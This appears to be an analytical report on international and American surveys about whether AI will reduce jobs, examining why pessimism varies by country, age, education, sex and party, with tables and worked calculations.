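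China is by far the most populous country missing from the survey. It has about 1.4 billion people, more than a third of everyone living outside the 37 countries, and there is some reason to think its public is unusually hopeful about AI's effect on jobs. In October and November 2024, the polling company Ipsos asked 23,721 adults in 34 countries whether AI would lead to many new jobs in their country. People in China were the most optimistic and Hungarians the least, according to Voronoi's *China is the Most Optimistic About AI Job Creation*.

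The Ipsos result does not show how Chinese adults would have answered Pew's survey, because a country's rank on expecting new jobs is a poor guide to its rank on expecting job losses. Hungary came last in the Ipsos ranking, and only 6% of Hungarians in Pew's survey expected more jobs, about the same as the 5% of Americans. But the share expecting fewer jobs was 21 percentage points lower in Hungary than in the United States.

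Adding China would hardly change Pew's median of 46%, whatever Chinese adults said. The median of 38 countries is halfway between the 19th and 20th shares, so a very low Chinese share would move it only halfway from 46% to the next share down. An average weighted by population would be much more sensitive, because China would make up about 24% of the 38 countries' population. Every 10 points between the Chinese share and the average for everyone else would move the combined average by about 2.4 points.

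## Why job pessimism is higher in richer countries

Uncertainty probably explains much of the gap between rich countries and places such as Mexico, where many people have no firm view, but it explains almost none of the gap between the United States and Nigeria. Other common explanations are that richer countries have more of the office work that AI can do, that their people have heard more about AI, and that people in poorer countries expect to gain from economic growth. Each fits some of the 37 countries but clearly not others.

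### How much of the gap is uncertainty

If pessimism is lower in poorer countries because more people there are unsure, rather than because more are optimistic, the gap should shrink when only definite answers are counted. Among Americans who gave a definite answer, 83% expect fewer jobs, compared with 71% of all American respondents.

Mexico is a good test because more than 35% of its adults were not sure. Nacinovich (2026), in *El contundente pronóstico de los jóvenes*, an article for the Argentine news site El Destape, reported that 44% of Mexicans expected fewer jobs and 9% expected more. Between 53% and 64% therefore gave a definite answer, depending on how many chose "not much difference". Among Mexicans with a view, the share expecting fewer jobs is between 69% (44 out of 64) and 83% (44 out of 53).

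The table also includes Kenya and Nigeria. A large share of Kenyans were unsure too, and only minimum figures for Kenya can be worked out from news reports. The figures for Nigeria assume that at most 35% of Nigerians were unsure. The gaps are in percentage points and are calculated from unrounded figures.

| Country | Fewer jobs, all adults | Fewer jobs, definite answers | Gap with US, all adults | Gap with US, definite answers |
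|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 71% | 83% | – | – |
| Mexico | 44% | 69% to 83% | 27 | 0 to 14 |
| Kenya | at least 36% | at least 56% | at most 35 | at most 26 |
| Nigeria | 26% | 26% to 40% | 45 | 43 to 57 |

Excluding respondents who were unsure narrows the 27-point gap between Mexico and the United States by at least 13 points, and may close it. The gap between Nigeria and the United States hardly shrinks and may grow.

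A second calculation doesn't need the missing not-sure figures because it counts only people who expect AI to change the number of jobs. Within this group, 93% of Americans expect fewer jobs (71 out of 76), as do 89% of Hungarians, 83% of Mexicans and 49% of Nigerians. On this measure, Mexico is much closer to Hungary than to Nigeria.

Both calculations ignore how unsure people would answer if they had to choose, which Pew did not record. The size of the uncertainty effect depends on those answers. Suppose 40% of Mexicans were unsure, and half of the unsure in both countries would pick "fewer jobs". The totals would then be 78% in the United States and 64% in Mexico, a gap of 14 points. If only a quarter would pick it, the gap would be just over 20 points.

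In a 2018 survey of ten advanced and emerging economies, Pew Research Center asked how likely it was that robots and computers would do much of the work people do now. Large majorities in every country thought this at least probable, and large majorities thought ordinary people would then have a hard time finding jobs. People were most certain that machines would take over the work in Greece, South Africa and Argentina, two of which are middle-income. People in those countries did not seem relaxed about automation when asked how likely it was, though the 2018 questions covered robots as well as AI and looked 50 years ahead.

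"Not sure" was the most common answer in the Philippines in Pew's survey. But The Express Tribune's *AI job fears vary across regions* reports that in a different international poll, the Philippines had the highest concern about AI-driven job losses of any country, with a net score of +61. Filipinos may well be worried about their jobs and still doubt that anyone can predict how many jobs the country will have in 2046.

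Uncertainty also seems to matter within countries. In many middle-income countries, richer and better-educated people were more likely to expect job losses, and TechSpot attributes much of that difference to greater uncertainty among everyone else.

Not-sure answers mattered less for the change over time in the United States. The share of Americans who were not sure fell from 16% to 14% between 2024 and 2026, according to Pew Research Center. Among Americans who gave an opinion, the share expecting AI to lead to fewer jobs rose from 77% to 83%, or by about 5.5 points, compared with 7 points among all adults. Most of the increase came from people who would once have said AI would not make much difference.

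### Office work and exposure to AI

TechSpot suggests that job pessimism is higher in richer countries because people there fear AI will mostly take white-collar jobs, and cites a prediction to that effect by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. Chatbots can do office tasks such as drafting a letter or checking an invoice, but not farm work such as harvesting cassava. If TechSpot's explanation is right, pessimism should be highest where the most people do work that AI can do.

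*Gen-AI* (2024), by Cazzaniga and colleagues at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), estimates the share of such jobs. The table shows the results.

| Share of all jobs | Advanced economies | Emerging economies | Low-income countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed to AI | 60% | 40% | 26% |
| Exposed, and AI more likely to assist the worker | 27% | 16% | 8% |
| Exposed, and AI more likely to replace the worker | 33% | 24% | 18% |

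The IMF started from an index by the economists Felten, Raj and Seamans, who matched ten uses of AI, such as translation and image recognition, to 52 human abilities. The index scores each occupation by how much it depends on those abilities, according to an American database. The IMF counted an occupation as exposed if it scored above the median. It then assessed whether AI would assist or replace the worker, using features of the job such as responsibility for others and the training it requires. Judges are highly exposed but unlikely to lose their jobs to AI, while clerks are exposed and easier to replace. The IMF then counted how many people work in each occupation in each country.

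The 60% is a relative figure because the cut-off is the median occupation. It does not mean AI can do 60% of jobs in rich countries.

The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, assessed tasks instead of abilities and looked only at generative AI, which produces text and images. For *Generative AI and Jobs* (2025), Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues took nearly 30,000 task descriptions from Poland's official list of occupations. They asked 1,640 Polish workers how far AI could automate a sample of these tasks, had experts review the ratings, and used a language model to score the rest. They estimated that 34% of jobs in high-income countries have some exposure to generative AI, compared with 11% in low-income countries and 25% worldwide. High-income countries have slightly less than a fifth of the world's workers and low-income countries less than a tenth, so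 the figure for middle-income countries must be about 24%.

Pew surveyed no low-income countries, so the relevant comparison is between rich and middle-income countries. The gap in the share of jobs exposed to AI is about 20 points in the IMF's estimates and 10 in the ILO's. For jobs where AI is more likely to replace the worker, the IMF's gap is only 9 points. Exposure does rise with income, as this explanation requires, but these gaps are modest compared with the 27-point gap in job pessimism between the United States and Mexico.

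Both organisations give an occupation the same score everywhere, so a bookkeeper in Lagos is rated as exposed as one in London. The differences between countries come entirely from the mix of occupations. But the Lagos bookkeeper may earn less, which makes replacement less worthwhile, and may have a less reliable internet connection. The gap in near-term risk between richer and poorer countries is therefore probably wider than either estimate implies.

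Among rich countries, exposure to AI predicts pessimism poorly. Close to 70% of British jobs are exposed by the IMF's method, and in 2025 the Bank of Korea, working with the IMF, estimated that about half of South Korean jobs are. Yet 76% of South Koreans expect fewer jobs, compared with 61% of Britons. Exposure also doesn't easily explain why the share expecting fewer jobs is at least 10 points higher in Kenya than in Nigeria, since both countries have large farming and informal sectors and relatively few office workers.

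Other polls give mixed evidence on the link with white-collar work. In an international poll that GZERO Media (2026) covered, people in advanced economies were generally the most pessimistic about AI and especially worried about white-collar and entry-level jobs, which fits the exposure explanation well. But when the financial data company S&P Global (2026) asked adults with internet access whether AI might replace their own job, about half in the United States and China agreed, compared with two-thirds in both South Korea and India, which is by far the poorest of the four countries.

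Indians with internet access are younger, better educated and more likely to work in offices than Indians in general, so the S&P result may support the exposure explanation after all. People in exposed jobs could be equally worried in every country, and rich countries could have more people in those jobs. Testing that would require data on each respondent's occupation.

Timing is another difficulty, because people in emerging economies were already more optimistic about AI before ChatGPT was released in November 2022. The World Economic Forum's *Emerging Economies More Optimistic about Artificial Intelligence, Survey Finds* (2022) reported this from an Ipsos survey of 19,504 adults in 28 countries, conducted when few office workers anywhere had used a tool that could write a report for them. The questions were about AI in general, so this doesn't prove that the gap in job expectations is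 equally old, but it suggests that part of the difference in attitudes comes from something other than generative AI and office work.

### How much people have heard about AI

People who have heard a lot about AI may have heard mostly about layoffs. If this explains the greater pessimism in richer countries, people there should have heard more about AI, and within each country the people who have heard the most should expect the most job losses.

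In Pew's 2025 survey of 25 countries, Poushter and colleagues found a strong positive correlation between GDP per person and the share of adults who had heard or read a lot about AI. Across the countries, a median of 34% had heard a lot, 47% a little and 14% nothing at all. The South African technology site IT-Online reports that the share who had heard a lot ranged from 12% in Kenya to 53% in Japan. In India it was 14%.

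The 2026 figures for rich countries are similar. АПН lists nine where more than half of adults had heard a lot about AI (Australia, Britain, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore and Sweden), followed by Hungary at 49%, the United States at 48% and Canada at 47%. Published figures for seven of these twelve countries also include the share of adults who expect AI to lead to fewer jobs.

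| Country | Heard or read a lot about AI | Fewer jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | over 50% | 76% |
| Britain | over 50% | 61% |
| France | over 50% | 60% |
| Japan | over 50% | 49% |
| Hungary | 49% | 50% |
| United States | 48% | 71% |
| Canada | 47% | 61% |

Awareness and job pessimism show no sign of a relationship in this group. The fewer-jobs share averages 61.5% in the four countries above the halfway mark for awareness and 60.7% in the three below it. South Korea, which ties with Australia as the most pessimistic country, is not on АПН's list of high-awareness countries. The awareness figures are close together, so they could easily hide a weak link, but awareness cannot explain the 27-point gap between Japan and Australia.

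The results for individuals fit this explanation better. According to TechSpot, people with high awareness of AI are more concerned about its impact on jobs. Nacinovich writes that, across the 37 countries, being better informed does not reduce the fear of job losses. Neither gives the size of the difference, which determines how much awareness could explain. If people who have heard a lot about AI were 20 points more likely than their compatriots to expect fewer jobs, the 36-point difference in awareness between Kenya in 2025 and the United States in 2026 would produce a gap of only about 7 points between the two countries, compared with an actual gap of up to 35 points.

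Data from Mexico allow a rough check on how strong the link between awareness and pessimism would have to be. Nacinovich reports that 39% of Mexicans aged 18 to 34 had heard a lot about AI, compared with 6% of those over 50, and that 51% of the younger group and 30% of the older group expected fewer jobs. If awareness alone caused that 21-point gap, about 90% of highly aware Mexicans and 26% of all others would have to expect job losses. A 64-point difference among Mexicans would be extraordinary, so awareness may contribute to the age gap, but something else must be involved too.

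It is also unclear whether awareness of AI causes pessimism about jobs or only accompanies it. People who already fear for their jobs have a good reason to read about AI, and office workers will hear about it from colleagues even if they don't follow the news.

Awareness might also matter mainly because it leads people to form an opinion, whether positive or negative. India and Kenya have very low awareness and are among the eight countries with the highest shares of unsure adults, so the awareness and uncertainty explanations may partly describe the same thing. The overlap is far from complete, though, since Hungarians have heard as much about AI as Americans have but are nearly twice as likely to be unsure about jobs.

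### Growth, youth and catching up

People whose country has grown richer during their lifetime may expect a new technology to continue the trend, while people in a country where wages have stagnated may see it as another threat. Consistent with this, Barford, Mugeere and Occhini, who worked on a survey of young adults in ten countries in Africa and South Asia, found young people there generally more optimistic than their Western peers about how AI could improve their work prospects and social lives (allAfrica, 2026). Nearly 80% of respondents expected AI to improve education and learning, the South African technology site Stuff reported.

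The ten countries were Angola, Kenya, India, Nepal, Nigeria, Sierra Leone, Tanzania, Uganda, Zambia and Zimbabwe. The survey included no Western country, so the comparison with Western peers has to rely on other research that asked different questions. The result also concerns what young people hope AI will do for them, and they could have such hopes while expecting fewer jobs nationally. It is evidence that they are hopeful, but it does not test whether growth or a young workforce is the reason.

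A 2024 Pew survey of 36 countries could help test whether general economic pessimism drives the answers about AI. A median of 57% expected children in their country to grow up financially worse off than their parents, and this view was especially common in rich countries. If general pessimism does drive the AI answers, the countries most pessimistic about their children should also have the largest shares expecting AI to lead to fewer jobs. Within each country, the most pessimistic people should also be the most likely to expect fewer jobs. No published study seems to have compared the two sets of answers.

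Nigeria's young population fits the outlook explanation, since half of Nigerians are under about 18 or 19. But Kenya is nearly as young and its economy has grown faster in most recent years, yet Kenyans are much more pessimistic than Nigerians about AI and jobs. Japan also fits the explanation poorly. It has one of the oldest populations in the world and has had decades of slow growth, but the share of Japanese who expect AI to lead to fewer jobs, 49%, is among the lowest published for a rich country.

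Age differences within countries also make it harder to attribute a country's optimism to its young population. In many of the countries surveyed, young people are more likely than older people to expect job losses, by 21 points in Mexico. If age had the same effect everywhere and nothing else mattered, countries with younger populations would be more pessimistic. A young population could still make a country hopeful through faster growth or a sense of momentum.

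South Korea shows that people can welcome AI and still expect it to reduce the number of jobs. In the 2025 survey, only 16% of South Koreans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with about half of adults in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece. A year later, 76% of South Koreans expected AI to lead to fewer jobs. A positive attitude to AI in Nigeria would therefore not by itself explain Nigerians' answers on jobs.

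The Nordic countries may be a similar case. The poll that The Express Tribune covered found some of the lowest concern about AI-driven job losses in Sweden (−44), Norway (−43) and Denmark (−42), all rich countries with generous support for people out of work. Western Europe scored −22 overall, compared with +22 for South Asia and +27 for South-East Asia, the reverse of Pew's pattern. A Swede with good unemployment insurance can expect fewer jobs without worrying much, while an Indonesian without any may worry about a loss that is far from certain. Some of the apparent difference in economic outlook could therefore disappear or reverse when a pollster asks about concern instead of expectation.

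### Why 37 countries cannot settle it

A researcher with the full national table could calculate how closely the share of people expecting fewer jobs follows GDP per person, exposure, awareness and growth, but these factors are correlated with each other. Rich countries have more office workers, more news about AI, older populations and slower growth, and Pew has usually interviewed their people by telephone or online rather than at home. If one of these factors correlates with pessimism, the others will therefore tend to as well.

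Entering several factors into one regression, which estimates the effect of each while holding the others constant, helps only a little. When two factors have a correlation of *r* with each other, the variance of each estimated effect is larger by this amount:

variance inflation = 1 / (1 − r²)

If exposure and awareness had a correlation of 0.9 across countries, the variance of each factor's estimated effect would be 1 / (1 − 0.81), or about 5.3, times as large as if they were uncorrelated. The 37 countries would then be about as informative about the separate effects as seven countries in which the two factors were uncorrelated. Controlling for growth, age and interview mode as well would make the estimates even less precise.

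The survey provides fewer than 37 independent observations because countries influence each other. YouGov, a polling company, surveyed nine countries and found English-speaking publics consistently more likely to be negative about AI than Western European ones. Australians, Americans, Britons and Canadians read many of the same articles and hear the same executives, so treating them as four independent observations of the effect of national income overstates the evidence.

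The causes may also form a chain. Higher income leads to more office work, office workers hear more about AI, and people who have heard more are less likely to answer "not sure". In that case, a regression that holds awareness constant would remove part of the effect of office work and understate the importance of exposure. A regression that leaves awareness out would attribute effects of the news media to exposure. The data alone can't show which regression is right.

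Finally, a pattern among countries may not hold among individuals. The sociologist William Robinson (1950) gave the classic demonstration, using the 1930 American census. States with more immigrants had lower illiteracy, with a correlation of about −0.5, but immigrants were slightly more likely to be illiterate than people born in the country. Immigrants had mostly settled in states where the rest of the population was well educated. Age may be another example in the Pew survey, where pessimism is less common in countries with younger populations but more common among young people.

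### Data that could separate the causes

The most useful data would be the individual answers from all 37 countries, which Pew usually releases some time after a report. Researchers could then compare people within the same country, where GDP, national growth and usually interview mode are the same for everyone. Awareness would look far more important than the national figures suggest if highly aware Kenyans answered much as highly aware Americans do, but not if the two groups still differed by 20 or 30 points.

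Testing the exposure explanation would require each respondent's occupation in enough detail to assign an IMF or ILO exposure score. "Office worker" would be too broad, because a clerk and a manager face very different risks. The explanation would gain a lot of support if accountants in Mexico were about as pessimistic as accountants in Canada and the gap between the countries came from how many accountants each has.

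To test the role of uncertainty, a pollster could offer "not sure" to a random half of a national sample and ask the other half to choose among the remaining three answers. Doing this in Thailand, the Philippines and a few rich countries would measure how undecided people divide, replacing the assumptions in the Mexican calculation. To test the role of awareness, the pollster could give a random half of respondents a short factual text about AI at work before asking the jobs question.

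Repeating the survey would also help separate the effect of awareness from that of national income. Awareness is likely to rise quickly in countries where it starts at 12% or 14%, while income and the mix of occupations will change slowly. If the share of people expecting fewer jobs in India and Kenya rose sharply within two or three years, greater awareness would be a more plausible reason than national income. The comparison would start from 2026 in every country except the United States.

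## Who expects job losses and what else they think about AI

АПН reports that in the 37-country survey, younger adults are more likely than older ones to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, while older adults are more likely to be concerned about AI in daily life. The groups most likely to expect job losses are therefore often not the ones most likely to dislike AI.

### Young and old

Pew's international reports usually compare adults aged 18 to 34 with those aged 50 and over. In Mexico, 51% of the younger group expected fewer jobs, compared with 30% of the older group, a gap of 21 points. The gap in the United States is only about 6 points. Pew's American results use different age bands, but regrouping them gives roughly 73% for people under 35 and 68% for people over 50.

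Some of the age gap in Mexico could come from older people being less sure. If 25% of Mexicans under 35 were not sure, the 51% who expected fewer jobs would make up 68% of those with a definite answer. In the older group, 30% expected fewer jobs, which would also be 68% of those with a definite answer if 56% of the group were not sure. That share is high but not implausible, since more than 35% of all Mexican adults were unsure.

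Pew Research Center asked Americans in February 2026 about AI's impact over the next 20 years. The full title of its *Young adults are more skeptical about AI's future impact* (2026) describes older adults as "more unsure".

Young people also have more at stake. Someone aged 25 in 2026 will be 45 when the 20 years in Pew's question end, while most people over 65 have already stopped working. *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (McClain, 2026) found that young Americans were the most likely to think AI would be bad both for society and for themselves. In May 2026, 60% of Americans under 30 told YouGov (2026) they were somewhat or very worried that AI would replace jobs they relied on.

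About 27% of Americans aged 18 to 34 think that they or someone they know has already lost a job because of AI, according to a poll in Axios' *AI optimism fades among young adults* (2026). That figure can easily overstate the number of jobs lost to AI, because dozens of friends and colleagues can know about the same lay-off, and an employer may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway. But the belief may still affect what young people expect.

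The pattern extends beyond the United States. The European Commission found the same fear among younger workers, according to *Most Americans under 30 are now more worried than excited about AI* (Stan, 2026).

### The American trend since 2024

The American rise from 64% to 71% is the only trend available for the jobs question. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) breaks it down by age. The last two columns of the table are estimates that divide the national increase among the age groups, using each group's approximate share of the adult population.

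| Age | Fewer jobs, 2024 | Fewer jobs, 2026 | Change in points | Share of adults | Points added to the national figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 61% | 73% | +12 | 20% | 2.4 |
| 30–49 | 66% | 74% | +8 | 33% | 2.6 |
| 50–64 | 69% | 72% | +3 | 24% | 0.7 |
| 65 and over | 58% | 63% | +5 | 23% | 1.2 |
| **All adults** | **64%** | **71%** | **+7** | **100%** | **6.9** |

Adults under 50 account for about 5 points of the 7-point increase. Those under 30 make up a fifth of the adult population but account for about a third of the increase. They were less pessimistic than adults aged 30 to 64 in 2024, but that difference had disappeared by 2026.

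The national increase is too large to be due to chance. If the 2024 survey was about as precise as the 2026 one, the margin of error for the change is about 2.4 points. The age groups are smaller, so their margins are wider. With 400 people under 30 in each survey and a design effect of 1.5, the margin for their change would be about 8 points, well below the 12-point change in that group. With 1,000 people aged 50 to 64 in each survey, the margin would be about 5 points, so the 3-point rise in that group could easily be due to chance. The 5-point rise among people over 65 is borderline.

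Pew's change in survey method can't explain the increase either, because both jobs surveys came after it. Pew Research Center says its panel surveys were entirely online until June 2024 and have since included some telephone interviews.

Two surveys can't show when opinion changed. It may have moved steadily or jumped in the months before June 2026. We also can't tell whether the same change happened in the other countries, which were each surveyed only once.

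### Education and income

TechSpot reported that unsure answers account for much of the difference in job pessimism between education and income groups in middle-income countries.

| | Fewer jobs | Other definite answers | Not sure | Fewer jobs, among definite answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More education | 50% | 30% | 20% | 63% |
| Less education | 35% | 21% | 44% | 63% |

The better-educated group looks 15 points more pessimistic only because more of its members have a view. Among people with a view, the two groups are equally pessimistic. If only 32% of the less-educated group were unsure, but the same share of the group expected fewer jobs, 51% of those with a view would expect fewer jobs. The gap among people with a view would then be 11 points, and uncertainty would explain only about a quarter of the 15-point gap. The phrase "much of the difference" suggests that the real countries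 are closer to the first case.

Pew Research Center sorts respondents by the International Standard Classification of Education, which makes school systems comparable, and it usually sets the dividing line for "more education" lower in poorer countries. For income, it generally compares people above and below the middle of their own country's range, so a Kenyan in the higher-income group may be poorer than a Canadian in the lower-income group.

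In the United States, the relationship with income is reversed, at least for worry. YouGov found that 56% of people with family incomes under $50,000 were worried about AI replacing jobs they relied on, compared with 47% of those with higher incomes. A family with few savings has more reason to worry about the same risk of losing work, so the difference doesn't show that poorer Americans think the risk is greater.

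A Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,531 Americans found that college graduates were the most worried about AI taking their jobs, according to da Costa in *61% of Democrats Fear AI Job Loss, Compared To 47% of Republicans*. Half of the graduates used AI tools regularly. The income and education results need not agree, even though graduates earn more on average, because the questions differed and many young graduates have low incomes. Graduates probably worry because they do more of the tasks that chatbots can do, and people on low incomes because they would suffer more from a lay-off.

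### Women and men

Women are more wary of AI than men are. In *Concern and excitement about AI*, Poushter, Fagan and Corichi (2025) found that across 25 countries in 2025, women, older people, people with less education and people who seldom used the internet were especially likely to be more concerned than excited. In *The Gender Gap in AI*, Park (2026) reports that similar shares of men and women in the United States now use chatbots, but men use them more often and women are more sceptical about what AI will do to their lives.

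None of this establishes that women are more likely to expect job losses, because people can be more concerned about AI without expecting it to reduce jobs. In the same 25-country results, older and less-educated people were also more concerned, yet these groups are often less likely to predict job losses. Women and men could also agree on how many jobs will disappear but disagree about whose jobs those will be.

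Some American evidence suggests that AI's effects on employment have differed by sex. *Women's jobs show greater vulnerability to AI than men's* (Adkins, 2026) reports estimates of how employment changed between 2017–19 and January 2023–June 2026 for each one-point rise in exposure to AI.

| Education | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| High school or less | +8.8% | −9.5% |
| Some college | +3.6% | −6.0% |
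| Four-year degree or more | +0.8% | +0.7% |
| **All** | **+6.3%** | **+0.2%** |

The gap between men and women is 18 points among people who did not go to college and very small among graduates. If personal experience drives expectations, American women without degrees should be much more pessimistic than men without degrees, and graduates of both sexes should give similar answers. This would be easy to check with the individual responses. The estimates are associations, and the comparison spans the pandemic, which changed men's and women's employment for reasons unrelated to AI.

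### Political party

By 2025, Democrats and Republicans in the United States were about equally concerned about AI in daily life. The share of Democrats more concerned than excited rose from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023 and 51% in 2025, according to Pew Research Center (2025). The Republican share fell 9 points after 2023 to 50%, according to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*. It must therefore have been about 59% in 2023, some 13 points above the Democratic share.

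Questions about work and the long term divide the parties more. In each of the polls below, Democrats were the more pessimistic side.

| Poll | What respondents said | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters/Ipsos | Concerned about AI's threat to jobs | 61% | 47% | 14 |
| YouGov, May 2026 | Pessimistic about AI's long-term effect on society | 59% | 46% | 13 |
| Axios-Harris | Expect AI to harm their career opportunities and wages | 40% | 32% | 8 |

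The Washington Times (2026), which reported the Axios-Harris figures, also notes that Democrats have a large advantage among young registered voters. Age therefore probably explains some of the party gap on jobs, but it can't explain all of it. In Pew's June survey, younger and older Americans differed by about 6 points on the jobs question. If the same difference applies here, even a party whose members were all under 35 would be only about 6 points more pessimistic than one whose members were all over 50.

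A more likely reason is that Republicans control the White House. They also trust the country more to regulate AI. In American polls, supporters of the president's party tend to be more cheerful about the economy, and the parties' views switch when the presidency changes hands. If this explains the gap, it could reverse after an election even if people learn nothing new about AI.

### The gap between rich and poor

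Pew also asked whether AI would increase or decrease the gap between rich and poor. АПН reports that more people expected an increase than a decrease in all 37 countries, including Nigeria, which was an exception on the jobs question. In most countries, no more than 10% thought AI would narrow the gap. The share was highest in Pakistan, at 24%.

The five countries where people most often expected a wider gap are also among the most pessimistic about jobs.

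| Country | AI will widen the gap | AI will lead to fewer jobs | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 54% | 76% | 22 |
| Australia | 52% | 76% | 24 |
| United States | 46% | 71% | 25 |
| Greece | 42% | 68% | 26 |
| Canada | 41% | 61% | 20 |

South Korea and Australia were the only countries where a majority expected a wider gap, and the share was 41% or lower in the 32 countries outside the table. Even where both expectations were common, far fewer people expected greater inequality than expected job losses. In the United States, 71% expected fewer jobs and 46% expected a wider gap, so at least 25% of Americans expected job losses but did not say the gap would widen.

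One reason is that the inequality question is harder. A person who has read about lay-offs can answer the jobs question quickly, but predicting the gap between rich and poor also requires a view about profits, taxes and prices. Horváth notes that relatively many people could not give a definite answer. Another reason is that one outcome can happen without the other. If AI replaced mostly well-paid office workers, there could be fewer jobs and a smaller gap between those workers and other workers, although the gap between the owners of the AI companies and everyone else would probably grow.

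People on the left are more likely than people on the right to expect AI to widen the gap. In the United States the difference is 31 points and the national figure is 46%, which implies roughly 60% on the left and 30% on the right. Outside the United States, Pew identifies left and right by asking people to place themselves on an ideological scale, as Poushter and colleagues explain in the methodology for the 2025 survey.

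The 31-point gap is more than twice as large as any of the party gaps above. Part of the difference is because comparing the two ends of a scale leaves out moderates, whom party comparisons include. The gap is also larger because people on the left generally see inequality as a bigger problem and more readily blame the economic system for it, whatever the technology. Their answers about AI may reflect their views of how economies work as much as their expectations of AI.

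In June 2026, 51% of Americans said AI would increase the gap between rich and poor countries, 7% said it would decrease it, 16% expected little difference and 25% were not sure, according to Pew Research Center. The questionnaire from Pew Research Center (2026) pairs this question with a separate one on the economic gap, and each person saw "increase" and "decrease" in the same order both times. Almost twice as many Americans were unsure about AI's effect on the gap between countries as about its effect on jobs (25% against 14%).

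### Concern and excitement about AI in daily life

Across the 37 countries, a median of 37% were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and a median of 41% were equally concerned and excited. The share who were more concerned was highest in Australia (53%), the United States and Brazil (both 52%) and Canada (50%). Brazil is the only middle-income country of the four.

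In 2025, the medians across 25 countries were 34% more concerned than excited about AI, 42% equally concerned and excited, and 16% more excited than concerned. The 2026 survey covered a different set of countries, so the rise from 34% to 37% doesn't measure how much concern grew. The actual increase may well be larger. Ten of the twelve countries that Pew added in 2026 are middle-income, and concern is generally lower in middle-income countries, as a chapter title in the report by Lippert and colleagues indicates, so adding them should have pulled the median down.

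Where concern has grown in recent years, it has grown mainly among young adults. According to АПН, this is most noticeable in Poland, Sweden, Brazil, Japan and Australia. The United States fits the pattern, and the change there was quick. The table gives McClain and Park's figures for the percentage of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI.

| Age | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
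|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 31% | 29% | 42% | 39% | 47% | 55% |
| 30–49 | 34% | 34% | 48% | 47% | 48% | 51% |
| 50–64 | 41% | 43% | 59% | 56% | 52% | 47% |
| 65 and over | 43% | 45% | 61% | 59% | 56% | 59% |
| **All adults** | **37%** | **38%** | **52%** | **51%** | **50%** | **52%** |

Concern jumped in every age group between December 2022 and August 2023, the first months after the release of ChatGPT. The national figure has barely moved since, but only because changes among younger and older people cancelled out. Among adults under 30, concern has risen by 16 points since 2024, including 8 points between 2025 and 2026. The 8-point rise is close to the smallest change that can be detected in a subgroup of a few hundred people, but the 16-point rise is well above that. The share of adults under 30 who were mainly excited has fallen from 25% in 2021 to 11%.

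Among Americans aged 50 to 64, concern about AI fell from 56% to 47% between 2024 and 2026, while the share expecting fewer jobs stayed level or rose slightly, from 69% to 72%. People over 65 are the most concerned group and the least likely to expect job losses. In the country as a whole, the share expecting fewer jobs rose by 7 points in those two years, while concern rose by 1. This suggests that the jobs question measures more than whether people like AI.

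### South Korea

The contrast is sharpest in South Korea, where 76% expect fewer jobs, the same share as in Australia. In Australia, 53% are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. In South Korea, 21% are more excited than concerned, and an even smaller share are more concerned than excited. Only 9% of Americans are more excited than concerned. АПН lists just four other countries where excitement outweighs concern: Israel (29%), Ghana (27%), Nigeria (25%) and Bangladesh (10%).

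The year before, South Korea already had the lowest share of people concerned about AI among the countries surveyed, at 16%, followed by India at 19%, according to Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025).

In South Korea, 76% of people expect fewer jobs and fewer than 21% are mainly concerned about AI in daily life, so at least 55% must expect fewer jobs without being mainly concerned. The same subtraction gives a minimum of 23% in Australia and 19% in the United States.

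Most of the 55% who expect job losses are probably ambivalent about AI, since close to 60% of South Koreans or more must have said they were equally concerned and excited or given no answer. They seem to see both good and bad in AI and to count job losses among the bad.

Generative AI is an unlikely reason for their pessimism about jobs. It could affect 34.2% of South Korean jobs, ranking the country 33rd out of 34 members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, according to Seoul Shinmun's *AI가 바꿀 일자리, 한국은 3개 중 1개…34개국 중 꼴찌권* (2026). The newspaper attributes this to the large share of manufacturing and repetitive work, and says the risk of replacement is comparatively small. But South Korea also has more industrial robots per factory worker than any other country, and Pew's question let people decide what counted as AI. A car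 worker in Ulsan who counts robots as AI could reasonably expect it to reduce jobs and still enjoy using a chatbot.

South Koreans are more likely than people in any of the other 36 countries to expect AI to widen the gap between rich and poor. This suggests that they don't see job losses as harmless, even though fewer jobs might suit a workforce that is shrinking because of the country's low birth rate.

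## What other surveys found

On 22 September 2026, five days after Pew's report, the polling company Gallup published results from its own survey of 37 countries. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reported that optimism about AI outweighed concern across those countries. In at least six countries, both this finding and Pew's are true of the public, although they seem to contradict each other.

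Other polls covered subjects closer to Pew's. Gallup has asked Americans whether AI will reduce the number of jobs in the United States, and YouGov asked a similar question in nine Western countries. The Gallup International Association, which has no connection with Gallup, asked people in 61 countries about their own jobs, and The Express Tribune reported the results. Ipsos asked whether AI would create many new jobs. The Taipei Times covered a 2018 Pew survey about robots and computers. In the table, "usually" marks a pollster's normal practice.

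| Survey | Dates | Countries and sample | Mode | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | February–June 2026 | 37 countries, about 45,600 people | Face to face, telephone, online | Will AI lead to more or fewer jobs in the country over 20 years? | Median of 46% fewer, 9% more |
| Gallup and Microsoft | April–July 2026 | 37 countries, about 1,000 people in each | Usually telephone or face to face | Does AI make you feel each of several emotions? | Median of 72% with a positive emotion, 41% with a negative one |
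| Gallup, American poll | 2026 | United States | Usually online | Will AI reduce the number of US jobs over 10 years? | 79% yes |
| YouGov | August 2025 | 9 Western countries | Online | Will AI destroy more jobs than it creates? | 45% to 66% yes |
| Gallup International | October 2025–January 2026 | 61 countries, 60,458 people | Online in 37 countries, face to face in 13, telephone in 11 | Are you worried that AI could replace your job? | 36% worried, 46% not |
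| Ipsos | October–November 2024 | 34 countries, 23,721 people | Usually online | Will AI lead to many new jobs in the country? | China most optimistic, Hungary least |
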